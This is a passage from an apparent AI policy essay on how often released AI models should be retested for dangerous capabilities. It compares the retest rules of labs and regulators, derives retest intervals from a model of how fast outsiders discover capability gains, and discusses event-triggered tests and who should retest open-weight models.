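| Anthropic, current | Not explicitly | Risk Report every three to six months | Significantly more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | As needed | None | Major changes in conditions of use |
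| Google DeepMind | At the company's discretion | Regular, with no fixed number of months | A model reaching an alert threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the safety case no longer holds | Updated report every six months for top models, with exceptions | New tools, more inference compute, incidents, outdated tests |
| California SB 53 | No | Yearly review of the framework | New or substantially modified models; incidents, within 15 days |
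| New York RAISE Act | No | Yearly review of the framework | New or substantially modified models; incidents, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | No fixed duty | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Incidents |

Some of these rules set a period for retesting, but few include a reason for its length. Three months and six months are convenient fractions of a year, and neither companies nor regulators have based them on how fast people improve released models.

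### Deriving an interval

Running the same questions in the same scaffold will give the same score, apart from chance, because a released model's weights have not changed. A retest is useful only if it applies what people have learned since the last test about unlocking a model's capabilities, so the right interval between tests depends on how fast that knowledge grows.

The decay formula used earlier for undiscovered gains gives a rough answer. Let R be the headroom left at the time of a test and M the margin between the model's measured capability and the danger threshold, both in powers of ten of compute-equivalent gain. If people find half of the remaining headroom every h months, then after t months they have found

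R × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The margin is used up when this equals M. Solving for t gives

t = h × log₂(R / (R − M))

If M is as large as R or larger, outsiders never use it up.

A fourfold margin (M of about 0.6) is a natural choice, because Anthropic treated a fourfold rise in effective compute as enough to require a full assessment. With a 32-fold headroom (R = 1.5) and a half-life of nine months, the margin lasts 9 × log₂(1.5 / 0.9), or about 6.6 months. The table gives results for other inputs.

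| Headroom at release | Half found every 3 months | Every 9 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (R = 0.5) | never used up | never used up | never used up |
| 32-fold (R = 1.5) | 2.2 | 6.7 | 18 |
| 316-fold (R = 2.5) | 1.2 | 3.6 | 9.5 |

Six months is therefore a barely defensible interval in the middle case. If testing starts after six months and takes another month, the result arrives after the margin has gone. The interval is also proportional to h, so if AI agents double the speed of discovery, 6.7 months shrinks to 3.3. Anthropic lengthened its interval in 2024, before agents could do much of this work. Searching has become easier since then, which is a reason to shorten the interval again.

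A retest doesn't restore the margin by itself. If the model started exactly fourfold below the threshold and has gained a factor of four, the new test will find it at the threshold, and the developer will have to strengthen its safeguards. Only if the model is still at least fourfold below can the developer wait for another interval. As long as that remains true, retest number k is due

h × log₂(R / (R − kM))

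months after release. In the middle case, the first is due at 6.7 months and the second at 21. With a 316-fold headroom and the same half-life, the tests fall due at about 3.6, 8.5, 17 and 43 months.

The intervals between tests get longer because the easy discoveries come first. Testing every six months wastes effort by a model's third year and may leave gaps in its first. In the middle case, the headroom left a year after release is about 0.6, roughly the size of the margin. If a developer tests the model then or later and still finds it fourfold below the threshold, the formula implies that the developer never needs to test it again.

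### Why one discovery can defeat the schedule

That conclusion depends on discoveries adding up gradually, but the largest ones bring sudden gains. A tenfold gain like the one from reasoning training would exceed a fourfold margin, however recent the last test was.

Suppose the whole 32-fold headroom comes from one discovery, which has a 50 percent chance of being made in any nine-month period until somebody makes it. There is about a 40 percent chance that somebody makes it before the first scheduled retest at 6.7 months. After a year, there is a 40 percent chance that nobody has made it, so the average headroom left is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, the same as in the smooth version. In the smooth version, this is a fourfold gain, which the margin would cover. With one discovery, there is a 60 percent chance that no gain is left and a 40 percent chance that a 32-fold gain is left,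 against which a fourfold margin is almost useless. Two years after release, there is still a 16 percent chance that nobody has made the discovery.

Real models probably fall between these extremes, with many small improvements and an occasional large one. A developer can plan for the small ones by testing the model again on a regular schedule. When a large one occurs, it is important that the developer notices it and tests the model again soon.

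### Events that should prompt a test

The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model released in January 2024, might test it every six months, in July 2024 and January 2025. The scaffold that lets Heron translate whole programs appears in September, so the developer would not test its effect until January, four months later. If it instead tested whenever an important technique appeared, it could have a result in October.

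Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch agent benchmarks including GAIA, SWE-bench, MLE-bench and Cybench, which covers computer security. A jump in a model's score on one of them is a useful signal if its weights haven't changed. One practical rule would be to retest whenever an older model with a new scaffold outscores its own successor without one. The scaffold then improves the score by at least as much as a new model generation did, and developers don't have to estimate a compute-equivalent gain first. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 88.49 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would probably have triggered a retest under this rule.

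Researchers usually try new techniques on the newest models, so an old model may never appear on a leaderboard with the scaffold that would help it most. Developers therefore need to track new techniques as well as leaderboard scores. When a method greatly improves any model, including a competitor's, they can test it on every model they still offer.

Some events that call for a new test are decisions by the developer, such as raising the limit on reasoning, connecting new tools or allowing fine-tuning. The developer can test the effect of these changes before making them. Goemans and colleagues also discuss models that would keep learning after release. Their weights would change during use, so the same test could give different results from one month to the next.

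The main difficulty with event triggers is false alarms. Most of the dated discoveries came from the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, and a better score on those is weak evidence of better ability in biology. A full assessment after each discovery would take a testing team all year. Anthropic's old division between a preliminary check and a full assessment would help. The developer would first try the new technique on a small, private set of dangerous tasks, which agents could mostly run on their own, and order a full assessment only if the scores changed.

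Triggers also miss slow gains and any gains that a government or criminal group keeps secret. Ten separate improvements of 15 percent each compound to a factor of four (1.15^10), although none of them alone would attract attention. A scheduled test can catch slow gains, and sometimes secret ones, if the testers search for new methods themselves instead of waiting for someone to publish them.

Developers therefore need both. On the illustrative figures, a sensible plan for a hosted model would be a quick check after every important new technique, a full assessment that finishes within six months of release, another at about a year, and one every year after that until the company retires the model. The yearly tests allow for a late, large discovery, which the smooth formula ignores. A developer with many models could save effort by fully testing only the most capable one below each threshold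 and assuming that weaker models are below it too, but it would still have to check any model trained specially for a dangerous subject.

### Who would test open-weight models

If a retest gives a bad result, the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people, so it has less reason to pay for one and may prefer not to know. It may also have gone out of business or moved on to other products. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that rules aimed at organisations work poorly for open-weight models, because no single organisation is responsible for what happens to them.

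Government institutes are the most obvious candidates for retesting released models. AISI and CAISI already test Chinese open-weight models without controlling their release, and they can use classified information about attackers. University groups could do much of the testing of non-sensitive abilities, as they already do when they try new training methods on old models. Cloud companies that earn money by hosting open-weight models could contribute computing time, and they at least can change what they offer after a bad result.

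The testers could test a few base models, the strongest in each size class, instead of the thousands of fine-tuned versions that people have published. If the best open-weight model of a given size cannot do something dangerous with current techniques, older and weaker models of that size probably cannot either. If it can, testing the older ones adds little, because an attacker would download the better one. Small models are worth testing separately because far more people can run them on their own computers.

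The results would go mainly to defenders. Security teams would learn which attacks to expect, and companies that make DNA to order would learn which requests to screen more closely. Testers would have to warn them before publishing, since a public account of how to bring out a dangerous ability would also help attackers. Developers could also use the results when deciding whether to release their next model, because the gains outsiders got from the last one are the best available guide to what they will get from the next.
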